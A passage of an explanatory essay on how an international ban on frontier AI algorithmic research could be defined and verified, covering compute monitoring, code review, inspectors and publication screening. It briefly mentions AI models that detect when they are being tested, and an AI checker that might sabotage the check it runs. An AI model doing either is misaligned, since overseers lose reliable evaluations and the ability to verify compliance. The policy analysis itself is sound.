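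| Protein-structure model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if it uses existing techniques | Allowed if it uses listed techniques |
| Interpretability finding that improves training | Restricted if the gain is large | Allowed, since the aim was safety | Study allowed, new training method restricted | Study allowed, new method not usable in large runs |
| Distributed training method | Allowed if it saves no compute | Depends on the declared use | Restricted | Not usable in large declared runs |

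Only the protein model gets much the same answer throughout, and even that could change if its designers invented a new architecture for it.

The attention routine is hard to classify because, like other software that keeps chips busier, it reduces chip time but not the number of operations. Article VIII of the November agreement refers to "computational resources", which could mean either operations or chip time. The book's draft would restrict the routine if it improved AI efficiency in any way.

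A treaty cannot rely on an outcome rule about capability alone, because such a rule could miss distributed training. The method may save no compute, and may even waste some, but it could undermine the treaty by letting many small clusters, each below the monitoring limit, do the work of a large one. Both MIRI drafts therefore restrict it by name, although the November version does so only where it would enable superintelligence development outside monitored facilities. The approved list helps least here, since people using the method to avoid inspectors would not submit their code.

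Neither bill would forbid any of the five simply because it made general AI cheaper to train. Under ControlAI's draft, legality would depend on whether the research pursued automation, or whether an AI system had carried it out without human approval of each stage. A new optimiser could therefore be evidence of a serious crime if an AI system found it without that approval, even though a person could have found the same one lawfully.

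### Research that serves both safety and capability

The interpretability example is the hardest to deal with fairly, because the team could not have known when it started that its work would make training cheaper. Forbidding all such studies would stop research that might make AI safer, but allowing them means some restricted discoveries will happen by accident.

Scher and colleagues propose that each country set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. ControlAI's draft requires a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution does not deter people from coming forward. Both arrangements depend on researchers recognising the importance of their discovery and being willing to forgo credit for publishing it.

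Research intended to improve safety has limited protection under the November agreement. The agreement allows exceptions to its training limits for safety evaluations, but Article VIII's exemption covers specific applications and does not mention safety research. Critics argue that a research ban would slow the work needed to end the halt safely, because researchers learn from experiments on capable models and can use those models as assistants. A defender replied that safety teams could ask the governing body for more compute. That might work for a well-connected government laboratory, but a graduate student with an unusual idea would have a harder time getting compute this way.

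The conflict is sharpest in the British draft. Its definition of automated AI research includes designing and running evaluations of AI systems, so the ban would cover an AI system that did safety research on its own, which is one of the ways AI companies hope to make their systems safe. For its main offence, the draft also rules out the defences that the work was intended to be beneficial or was an adjunct to research for other purposes. This closes a loophole, since nearly any laboratory could call its work safety research.

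### Who would move the line?

Someone has to keep revising the definition as methods change. Scher and colleagues would give this job to a Research Controls division, which they compare to the American agency that decides what counts as a nuclear secret. Each member state would send a representative. The division would answer researchers' questions, reclassify topics and change the boundaries of prohibited research.

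In an emergency, the head of the technical body could broaden the restrictions immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. If a laboratory in either country discovered a much cheaper way to train models, that country's government could veto a lasting restriction on the method.

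The book's draft gives the decision to a council of 15 states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. If they failed to agree within 24 hours, a majority would decide. Under this rule, a single state could not protect its own discovery, but other countries could outlaw research in American or Chinese laboratories. It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting that, so the two vetoes are probably more realistic, even though they make the ban easier to block.

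A committee could also fail by granting too many exceptions, even if no one vetoed anything. Companies and universities would have strong reasons to request them, and officials could keep granting them while still claiming to enforce a ban. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the remaining restrictions were adequate, especially if the details of banned methods were secret.

The division would have its own secrecy problem. Its staff would need to understand a discovery to decide whether it is dangerous, and the agreement would send them accidental discoveries and controlled research from every member state. Representatives of rival governments would then work in the one office that collected the best ideas for getting around the compute limits. The division could restrict access to the details, but a government that could not see them would have to trust its rivals' account of what they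 had found.

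## Can forbidden experiments be seen in the use of AI chips?

Whatever research a treaty bans, the people doing it will usually need AI chips to test their ideas. Inspectors who already monitor chips to enforce a compute limit could also look for forbidden experiments, provided the experiments are too large to run on chips the inspectors don't know about.

Small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be easy to locate, and probably those with 10,000 too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become difficult below 100. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes clusters of about eight H100s as effectively undetectable.

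### What past innovations needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how much compute researchers use to develop new methods. It lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their training in detail. Many of the innovations were inherited from earlier versions. For each one, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper, including the ablations, and recorded the combined speed of the chips where possible. The last column below converts some of the results into time on the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, at 40 per cent utilisation.

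| Innovation | Operations in the published experiments | Hardware used, in H100-equivalents | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 | 2 hours |
| FlashAttention, a faster exact attention routine (2022) | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 | 1 day |
| Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and text (2022) | 1 × 10²³ | Unknown | 6 months |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words at once (2024) | 4 × 10²³ | Unknown | 2 years |
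| PTD-P, a way of dividing a model among many chips (2021) | Negligible | 484 | Too few chips |

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of around 10²¹ FLOP, the compute used to train GPT-2. The draft treaty's thresholds are looser than these limits. In 24 of the 36 cases, all the published experiments together used less than 10²² FLOP, the size at which monitoring of a single run would begin under the treaty. No case reached 10²⁴ FLOP.

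Nine of the innovations, a quarter of the total, used a negligible number of operations. Most of these do the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can test them in a few steps without training a whole model. A limit on total operations would miss them. But five of the nine ran on hardware with more capacity than 16 H100s, because they help large groups of chips work together. Inspectors would be more likely to notice those five by looking for the hardware.

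Requirements have also grown. Excluding the nine negligible cases, the operations used rose by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity rose by a factor of 2.14 a year. Chip performance per dollar rose by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so falling prices do not explain the growth. If both trends continued to 2028, experiments would be much easier to find, because the median innovation would take about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that need full training runs would take 10²⁴ FLOP.

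That projection may reflect researchers' habits more than their needs. Researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to save compute, and Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments and abandon failing ones earlier. They might also turn to methods that need less compute.

On the other hand, Barnett's totals cover only the published experiments. They leave out failed attempts, the earlier research that each paper built on, most later tests on larger models, post-training, and everything developed inside closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures are therefore a lower bound on what researchers used, though a more efficient team might have used less.

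*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) gives a rare account of the compute used to develop one model, the speech model Moshi. Failed runs took about a tenth of the development compute, and ablations took another tenth. If other projects are similar, counting failures would not change Barnett's picture much, but developing one model is different from searching for new methods. The same study suggests that post-training experiments could be easier to hide. Runs of less than one GPU-year (one chip working for a year) made up 60 per cent of Moshi's post-training compute. Sixteen such chips could finish any of these runs within about three weeks.

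### Do ideas have to be tested at scale?

AI companies follow small experiments with larger ones. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has described a process in which researchers try many ideas at small scale, test the promising ones at medium scale, and then move those that still work into larger experiments. Many ideas fail along the way, so someone who tested only on a small hidden cluster would not know which ones would fail at larger scale.

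AI companies spend heavily on experiments and other research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute budget in 2024. For two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent over slightly later periods. The rest paid for experiments, AI-generated training data, unreleased models and other research. MiniMax had the smallest budget, at $141 million. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for a chip, that would rent between 5,000 and 11,000 chips for a full year. A secret laboratory that worked the same way could not run on a small cluster, but one that copied ideas already proven elsewhere might need far fewer experiments.

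Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tried to separate the ideas that need scale from those that don't. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps small and large models about equally, and compute-dependent if its benefit depends on scale. Some compute-dependent advances make small models worse. They measured each advance by its compute-equivalent gain, the compute an older method needs to reach a given result divided by the compute the new one needs.

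They trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million weights. In the smaller model, the gain was 1.84 for layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, and 1.87 for rotary position embeddings, which track word order. Sparse attention, which compares each word with only some of the others, had a gain of 0.52, meaning it needed about twice as much compute as the ordinary method. In the larger model its gain was 0.96, meaning it needed only slightly more. A team with enough chips for only the smaller model would probably have given up on sparse attention.

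These experiments are too small to settle much. Sparse attention did not beat the ordinary method at either size, so the evidence for its advantage in large models comes from other researchers. The gain from combining three compute-independent methods also fell from 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger, so these methods may not be fully independent of compute.

The transformer complicates the argument that big ideas need big experiments. Sanderson and colleagues class it as compute-dependent, and Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage grows with scale. Yet Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the 2017 transformer paper showed a gain of between 20 and 50 on translation, and sixteen H100s could repeat all its experiments in two hours. Researchers could invent the transformer and see that it was promising without large runs, though they needed those runs to learn how well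 it would work at larger scales.

DeepSeek-V3 gives some idea of what a laboratory can do with restricted access to chips. Its Chinese developer trained the model with 2.8 million chip-hours, about an eleventh of what Meta used for the comparable Llama 3.1 405B, and on slightly worse chips. But even that run would have taken a 16-chip cluster about twenty years.

### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

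Economists have studied the same problem to learn whether AI systems doing research could speed up progress without more hardware. They treat labour and compute as the inputs to research, and measure how easily one can replace the other by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 the two are perfect complements, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips. When σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing better experiments.

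Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose over that period while compute became much cheaper. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two should be easy to exchange. The relationship they fitted was

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant,

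where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. This gave σ = 2.58.

They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so the number of such experiments is what matters. Models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as compute got cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which their model does not allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same 27 observations therefore support nearly opposite conclusions. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

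The difference matters a great deal for a ban. Suppose a secret group keeps all its researchers but has only 1 per cent of its former compute. Economists often use the formula

research effort = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where L is labour and the halves give both inputs equal weight. At σ = 2.58, the group's research effort falls to 35 per cent of its former level. At σ = 0 it falls to 1 per cent. Work that used to take a year would take about three years in the first case and a century in the second.

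Epoch AI has cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would leave the group with 4 per cent. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, because researchers can run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. It adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone can run has fallen over the past decade. If such experiments were essential, progress should have slowed. This is a good argument against σ being close to zero, though the number of researchers also grew and may have hidden some of the slowdown. Forethought thinks σ is probably between about 0.8 and 1, which would leave the group with 6 to 10 per cent.

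The question was still open in late 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a shortage of experimental compute as one of several possible bottlenecks, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves its effect to future research. A tight limit on chips would probably slow forbidden research considerably, but it would be risky to assume that the limit would stop it or that the remaining experiments would be large enough to see.

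### Reading the code of large training runs

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban. Three are meant to find forbidden training and experiments on chips that owners have declared to inspectors: reviewing training code, reviewing training data and classifying what the chips are doing.

The code review would work much like the November agreement's check against its list of approved techniques. Before the run, the developer would hand over all the training code and data and an estimate of the total operations. Inspectors from the United States and China would be at the data centre, and either side could demand changes or refuse permission. The agreement's technical body would decide in advance which small changes the developer could make during training, and could ask for copies of the model along the way.

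In Scher's version, the reviewer looks for any method that is both new and relevant to frontier AI. This would let a developer use a harmless new technique without waiting for someone to add it to a list, but the reviewer would have to judge whether a new method is relevant.

Under either version, human inspectors would see a company's most valuable methods. The November agreement forbids them to take data or storage devices out of the building, but they could still remember what they read. Scher therefore suggests having software do most of the reading and report only whether the code complies. Developers would have to trust the software not to leak their methods, and inspectors would have to trust it not to overlook anything.

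Inspectors could start reading code fairly soon, but proving that the chips ran that same code is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this. Devices on the cables between chips could record the data passing through, and a small cluster that both sides trust could rerun parts of the declared work to check that the results match. Power meters could show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. Many of these tools have yet to be built or seriously tested. Security features inside the chips might eventually do the same job, but Scher and colleagues think ones that could resist a capable state are two to five years away. Until inspectors have adequate methods, the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would require owners to switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify.

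Even a perfect review of the code would miss improvements that don't look like new techniques. An inspector checking a list of techniques would have found nothing unfamiliar in the Chinchilla correction, which only changed the balance between model size and training data. Another of Barnett's 36 innovations just raises one number in the formula that tracks word order. The parties could also limit such settings, but developers adjust them in ordinary work, and the list of limits would soon become very long.

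### Classifying what chips are doing

Many forbidden experiments would be too small for the code review. Inspectors could instead use software to classify the activity of all declared chips from outside signs, such as power use, memory traffic and the identity of the user. Cloud companies already offer tools for a similar task, detecting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. The software does not need to read the code, the data or the model, so it is much less intrusive than a code review.

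Telling training from inference is probably the easiest part, because with present methods chips exchange far more data during training. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting some chips with cables fast enough for running finished models but too slow for practically training large ones. With this method, inspectors could check a treaty's ban on all training at a site fairly well.

The November agreement is more permissive, since it allows small training runs and work on narrow AI. A researcher training a small model to predict protein shapes and one testing a forbidden optimiser on a small language model might use the same chips in nearly the same way. Scher accepts that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be hard to enforce by monitoring how chips are used. A classifier could still flag suspicious patterns, such as dozens of nearly identical short runs, but many legitimate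 projects would produce them too.

The more developed monitoring tools are also designed for larger projects. Baker and colleagues designed their proposals to oversee the use of thousands of chips for several months. An experiment that uses eight chips for a week is far below that scale, even if the chips are in a declared data centre.

### Checking the training data

Better data may account for more of the recent gains than better training methods, as Patel and Han found in small models, so a review of code alone would leave a large gap. Under Scher's third check, developers would keep a record of their training data and show it to inspectors. The inspectors would first need proof that the model was trained on those data. Researchers have proposed ways to prove this, but Scher does not consider them ready for use.

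The inspectors would then need a rule to apply. If the treaty limited the share of text written by AI systems, the inspectors could estimate that share with detection software. Forbidding better selection of ordinary web pages would be much harder, since developers also filter their data to remove duplicates and illegal material. The finished collection would not show whether someone had chosen its contents by running forbidden experiments elsewhere.

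This check is also the hardest to do without exposing confidential information, because training data can include medical records, trade secrets and classified documents. The November agreement would let inspectors see these only under supervision, with a log of who looked at what.

### Where a secret discovery would have to be used

Reviewing large runs is probably the strongest of these checks, despite its gaps, because inspectors would not have to catch the discovery itself. A method discovered on a home computer or in a hidden laboratory does not make any AI system more capable until somebody trains a model with it. To get the most from the method, its owner would want a large cluster, which inspectors are most likely to know about. The owner could use the method there and risk exposing it, or keep it on a small cluster and accept much slower progress. Inspectors could also find the method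 in the code years after its inventor had deleted every record of the original experiments.

Inspectors would have to cover far more than the well-known AI labs. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest belonged to cloud companies, smaller developers and other users, and a secret project might rent chips from any of them.

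A discovery that improves existing models would be harder to catch. The draft treaty limits further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new ones, but requires no approval for either below 10²² FLOP. If a new fine-tuning method greatly improved a model and took less than 10²² FLOP, its inventor could run it on 16 unmonitored H100s in a week or two.

Hidden data centres are a more serious weakness, because a state could both make a discovery and use it in one, and inspectors reading code at declared data centres would not see the work. Scher considers them the most difficult challenge for verifying a research ban. Scher and colleagues become unsure that a hidden data centre would be found once it is as small as about 1,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, one that size could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month and 10²⁵ in ten. If its researchers found a method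 that saved as much compute as the transformer, an estimated 7.2-fold, the ten-month job would take about six weeks.

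## How would inspectors check known laboratories?

Chip monitoring would miss many small experiments, even in data centres that inspectors know about. At a known laboratory, inspectors could also examine the research itself by reading code and plans, watching people work and asking them questions. A treaty would probably require any organisation likely to do restricted research to declare itself and accept such checks. OpenAI and Anthropic would be obvious candidates, because they could keep serving their existing models under a ban and so would still have many chips and many people who know how to use them.

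Scher's June 2026 catalogue lists 28 measures in four groups: eight for finding covert projects, twelve for declared organisations, five for checking how owners use declared chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher puts the most promising measures first in each group, weighing likely effectiveness against drawbacks such as lost privacy and further engineering. The order is an informal judgement, and there are no results to compare it with because no state has tried to enforce such a ban.

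Two of the twelve measures for declared organisations concern research on better chips, which MIRI's draft treaty also restricts. Only a few companies sell the software for designing advanced chips. Inspectors could work with them and with chip manufacturers to block forbidden designs, and could take finished chips apart to check for improvements. Algorithm researchers don't depend on suppliers like these, so inspectors would have to inspect the laboratories themselves.

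### Software that reads the code

Scher's first choice for declared organisations is an AI system that reads all their code, including research code that never reaches a product. It could also read experiment logs and research documents. Like the software for reviewing large training runs, it would report only whether the work complied, but it would also cover small experiments. Programmers already use automated tools to look for bugs and security flaws, and engineers could adapt some of them to look for treaty violations.

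A clean result would mean the system had recognised nothing forbidden in the code it read. Inspectors would still need to know that it had read all the code, every time, and that nobody had tampered with it. They would also need an AI system that was good at the task, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the check.

To recognise a new training method, the system needs a model with enough knowledge of AI research that it may also be able to do the research. Another measure in Scher's catalogue would keep models capable of restricted research off AI chips, so the inspectors might need an exception for their own model.

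### Inspectors in the building

Scher's second choice is to station full-time auditors in selected organisations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, though they work for the same government that licenses the plants. Rival states have also hosted each other's inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, according to AMC Insights (2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

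The inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for an object too large to leave the factory unseen. Someone can email a new training method out of an AI laboratory, so an auditor there has to follow the work closely enough to recognise the method when someone develops it. This is also harder than checking a power plant, which is supposed to run in much the same way every day, because a laboratory's purpose is to produce something new.

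*Article IX* of the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would allow auditors in former AI research organisations and in projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. An auditor could notice when the work no longer matched the laboratory's description and ask why. But one auditor can't follow hundreds of researchers, and few people are qualified. A note to the draft cites David Luan, the head of Amazon's laboratory for artificial general intelligence, who estimated in 2025 that fewer than 150 people were worth trusting with a huge compute budget to build a frontier model. Auditing would take less skill than building such a model, and a ban would leave many AI researchers looking for work, so enough auditors could probably be recruited.

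The host country might also turn inspectors away. US law on chemical weapons inspections lets the president reject an inspector who would pose a risk to national security or the country's economic well-being, and no court can review the decision. A similar rule for AI would help keep out spies, but a government could also use it to reject the inspectors most likely to understand what they saw.

Scher would also put monitoring software on work devices and have inspectors oversee it. Many companies, and agencies that handle classified information, already use programs that log what staff do and stop them from copying confidential files. Giving outside inspectors a role would be new. Automated analysis could screen the records so that people see only the suspicious ones.

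These logs would be good evidence of what someone did on a work laptop, but not of what they did on a personal one or on paper. States could reduce unrecorded work by making high-risk researchers work in secured rooms without their own devices. Scher ranks that measure last of the twelve. Even then, a researcher could think about a forbidden method at home, although testing it would usually still require chips.

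### Approval before research and publication

The rules could also require laboratories to register their research plans with inspectors before starting. In the United States, ethics boards already review studies on human subjects in advance, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews clinical trials. Those reviews are slow, but Scher thinks automation could make reviews of AI research plans much faster.

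A register records only what a laboratory intends to do, so its main use is to prevent honest mistakes. Scher argues that it would also make excuses harder. If inspectors found forbidden work, either they had wrongly approved the plan or the laboratory had evaded the register, which would itself be a flagrant violation. This argument leaves out research that drifts unintentionally from an approved plan. For example, a reviewer in 2017 could reasonably have approved the transformer as a translation project.

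Review before publication would catch some research that registration misses, because the results exist by then. Researchers would send their papers to the inspectors, who would use automated classifiers to help check them for restricted research. The United States already controls the publication of nuclear weapons designs and some patent applications. Computer scientists often put code online while they are still writing it, and those in high-risk areas would have to stop doing so.

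This kind of review could keep an accidental discovery from spreading. But it is poor evidence that a laboratory is complying, because people who knowingly did forbidden research would be unlikely to submit it.

### How many papers would a screen stop?

The number of papers submitted to arXiv, an archive where researchers usually post their work before peer review, gives an idea of the workload. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier. On 1 October, arXiv tightened its limits on how many papers each person can submit. Submissions still rose to about 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

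The share of papers that concern machine learning is uncertain, partly because researchers file them under several subjects. It has probably grown, since the Chinese technology writer 闻乐 (2026) reported that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled. The table therefore includes several shares. It assumes that nearly all papers are permitted and that the screen wrongly stops 1 per cent of those.

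| Assumed share in machine learning | Papers to screen each month | Permitted papers stopped each month | Permitted papers stopped each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 4,200 | 42 | about 500 |
| 30 per cent | 12,600 | 126 | about 1,500 |
| 50 per cent | 21,000 | 210 | about 2,500 |
| All of arXiv | 42,000 | 420 | about 5,000 |

At a share of 30 per cent, the screen would stop 126 permitted papers a month. By comparison, the September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators. If an expert needed a day to clear each of the stopped papers, six full-time reviewers would be enough, and an international agency could easily afford them.

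Most of the alarms would be false. Suppose one machine-learning paper in a thousand contained restricted research, and the screen caught 90 per cent of those. Each month it would flag about 11 restricted papers along with the 126 permitted ones, so about eleven of every twelve flagged papers would be false alarms. It would also miss about 15 restricted papers a year, and nobody can recall a method once other people have read it. A stricter screen would catch more restricted papers, but it would also stop more permitted ones.

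A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent may also be too low an estimate, because Article VIII is worded so vaguely that experts would disagree about some papers. At 10 per cent, the screen would stop 1,260 permitted papers a month and the agency would need about sixty reviewers.

Scher's proposal is narrower than this example, since only high-risk organisations and researchers would have to submit their papers. That would greatly reduce the workload, but a useful method could appear in a paper from a university that nobody had classed as high-risk. A ban would presumably reduce the number of machine-learning papers too. But Boboris thinks AI tools are contributing to the growth in submissions, and those tools would still exist.

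### Records and signed statements

Laboratories would probably accept record-keeping more readily than resident auditors, though Scher thinks it gives weaker evidence. Each laboratory would keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of what its chips had done, and give inspectors the records they asked for. Inspectors could compare these with the laboratory's public releases. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already declare relevant activities and give inspectors access to facility records.

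Cryptography can reveal changes to old records. In one common design, a computer calculates a short fingerprint for each record from the record's contents and the previous fingerprint. The laboratory keeps the records and gives inspectors each new fingerprint. If someone later changes a record, its fingerprint no longer matches the inspectors' copy. The laboratory can keep its work confidential until inspectors have a reason to ask for it, but this method doesn't help if a record was false from the start or was never made. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists such audit trails as a possible tool and warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

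Signed statements are cheaper still. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions periodically declare that the organisation has no restricted research under way or planned. The proposal follows the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' financial reports and imposes criminal penalties for false statements.

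Requiring several signatures helps because a company would have to deceive or recruit more people. If each of five signatories had an independent 30 per cent chance of knowing about a forbidden project and refusing to sign, the chance that at least one refused would be 83 per cent. But the chances would not be independent if managers chose the signatories or kept the project to a small team, and five honest people could then sign a false statement. Scher expects the measure to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. It would work better if researchers knew the rules and had a safe way to report violations, which is why the catalogue also includes training for researchers.

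### Unexplained gains

Inspectors could also look for the results of forbidden research. If a treaty has frozen both compute and methods, new models should not be much better than old ones. An unexpected jump in test scores would suggest that someone had broken one of the limits. Outside organisations such as METR already test AI models, though not for compliance with a treaty.

Scher sees this as most useful where governments won't allow closer inspection, since inspectors need the model but not the laboratory's code. However, a laboratory could withhold its best model. A new model's capabilities are also hard to predict, which makes it hard to tell which gains are unexplained. And some models now detect when someone is testing them, which makes their scores less reliable. A surprising result would therefore justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation, and inspectors could conclude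 even less from an ordinary result.

### Inspecting the whole laboratory

Scher thinks the best checks on declared organisations are automated and call in a person only when necessary. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes relying much more on people. Choussat and Khoja work at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. They published the proposal in August, a week after more than a thousand AI company employees asked the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

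Under what Choussat and Khoja call whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around the offices and data centres, question staff and examine equipment. They could also read, but not change, the company's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Choussat and Khoja compare this access to what a company's head of information security can see. AI systems, either the company's own or ones the inspectors trusted, would search the records and pick out possible violations for people to examine.

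Choussat and Khoja argue that inspectors could check known laboratories without new technology. They say most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log every experiment, so a company would mostly just have to let inspectors read these records. Inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most compute and check whether any were for research on more capable models. They could also check which skills a company's fine-tuning data was meant to teach, and allow work on safety or medicine while stopping the rest. Choussat and Khoja think this approach could work for many years while engineers built better tools.

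They are probably right that a company would struggle to carry out a large forbidden training run with inspectors in the building, because the run would need thousands of chips for weeks and too many employees would know about it to keep it secret. Their case is weaker for the small experiments that a research ban also has to cover. They mostly discuss rules for automated research and fine-tuning at companies that are still operating, and enforcing those rules is a narrower task than finding every attempt to improve an algorithm.

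The inspectors would also depend heavily on the company's own monitoring systems. These may be good enough if the company is breaking the rules without its government's knowledge, but a government that is behind the violation can order the company to leave things out of the logs. Baker and colleagues found a similar limit in other checks that rely on people, such as interviews and whistleblowing. States could introduce these checks with relatively little preparation, but how well they worked would depend on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal those people were. The technical checks that might fill this gap are not ready yet. Low-technology inspection is therefore the sensible place to start, but the evidence does not show that it is already enough against a determined state.

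Choussat and Khoja argue that if American and Soviet inspectors could enter each other's military bases and count nuclear warheads, inspectors can check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. The political comparison is fair, but the two jobs are different. Inspectors who disagree about the number of warheads can count again, while a second look at the logs may not settle whether an experiment is meant to improve general-purpose AI.

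The most common objection to this much access is that it would expose secrets, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes this argument about a more limited agreement to monitor large training runs, but it applies more strongly here. A single group of chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the military, so an inspector who checks it for forbidden work also learns about the rest. Whole-lab inspection would require daily access, whereas the 1963 talks on a full nuclear test ban failed partly because the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

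Choussat and Khoja reply that letting inspectors in would change little because AI companies already leak secrets. Staff move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal messaging systems, and a foreign state can bribe employees or break into computers. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the secrets of AI companies, but much less so for those of their military customers. An inspector could also remember a rival's best training methods and take them home to a hidden project, so inspections might spread the algorithms they were meant to keep out of use.

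Some engineers are trying to avoid the problem by checking much less. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes tools that would let a company prove a narrow claim while keeping its models and data private. A company might prove that a group of chips was only running finished models, or that a training run had followed agreed code. Amodo, a hardware firm, has an interest in this approach because it is building such a system, which is still a pilot. These proofs would help enforce limits on training, but they wouldn't show that a laboratory's staff weren't looking for a better algorithm.

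*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, treats human oversight, technical proofs and checks on infrastructure as complementary. It notes that some of these tools are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing. Combining the tools seems more realistic than relying on inspectors alone, especially if each side could start with the less sensitive sites.

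Another objection is that governments would classify their most important AI projects and keep inspectors out. In an online discussion of whole-lab inspection, a reader argued that national security agencies would resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology. A defender answered that a refusal would be grounds for pressure or sabotage, as it has been with nuclear enrichment plants. That threat could deter a state from closing a large data centre to inspectors, because its rival would know about the site. But the threat would be dangerous to carry out, and it would not work against a site the rival had never found. Choussat and Khoja would look for such sites through chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use, but these methods would be little help in finding a small cluster.

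## How would secret projects and individual researchers be found?

Inspectors can search a laboratory's records only if they know the laboratory exists. To find forbidden research elsewhere, they would have to start from people, purchases and buildings. The signs to look for depend on who is breaking the rules. Scher considers three kinds of violator: a state with a secret programme, an established company that cheats, and an academic or other researcher with few resources.

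### What each violator needs

A state programme has the most resources. It can buy the 1,000 or so H100s needed to reach the draft treaty's training limit in a month, guard its buildings and vet its staff. It is less clear how many people it needs. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors developers had named for three models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would know about a project, such as the people who build and maintain the data centres. A programme that only looked for better algorithms could be much smaller, since it would not have to turn its results into a product. Signs of a state programme would include chip purchases, electricity use, building work and experts who had dropped out of public view.

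A known company already has the chips and the researchers, so a forbidden experiment might take a few employees a few days. The company can't hide its offices, and the work would normally leave traces in its code, messages and chip logs. Scher describes such companies as generally law-abiding. Colleagues outside the project might notice it and object, a risk that a state programme staffed by selected loyalists would largely avoid.

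A lone researcher has the least equipment but is the hardest to notice. About half of the innovations in Barnett's 2025 study could have been developed with eight H100s. Scher expects that people with few resources, if they make any progress at all, will make it slowly, with contributions from many others, or through an entirely new approach. Some would be ideologically opposed to the ban and might publish their results or organise events, so inspectors could find them by reading what they post. A researcher who told nobody might leave no sign except an ordinary computer purchase.

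The law itself would deter many people. Scher guesses informally that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level if people believed governments would enforce the ban. Those who carried on would probably be the people most willing to take risks, or people whose government had told them to continue.

### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

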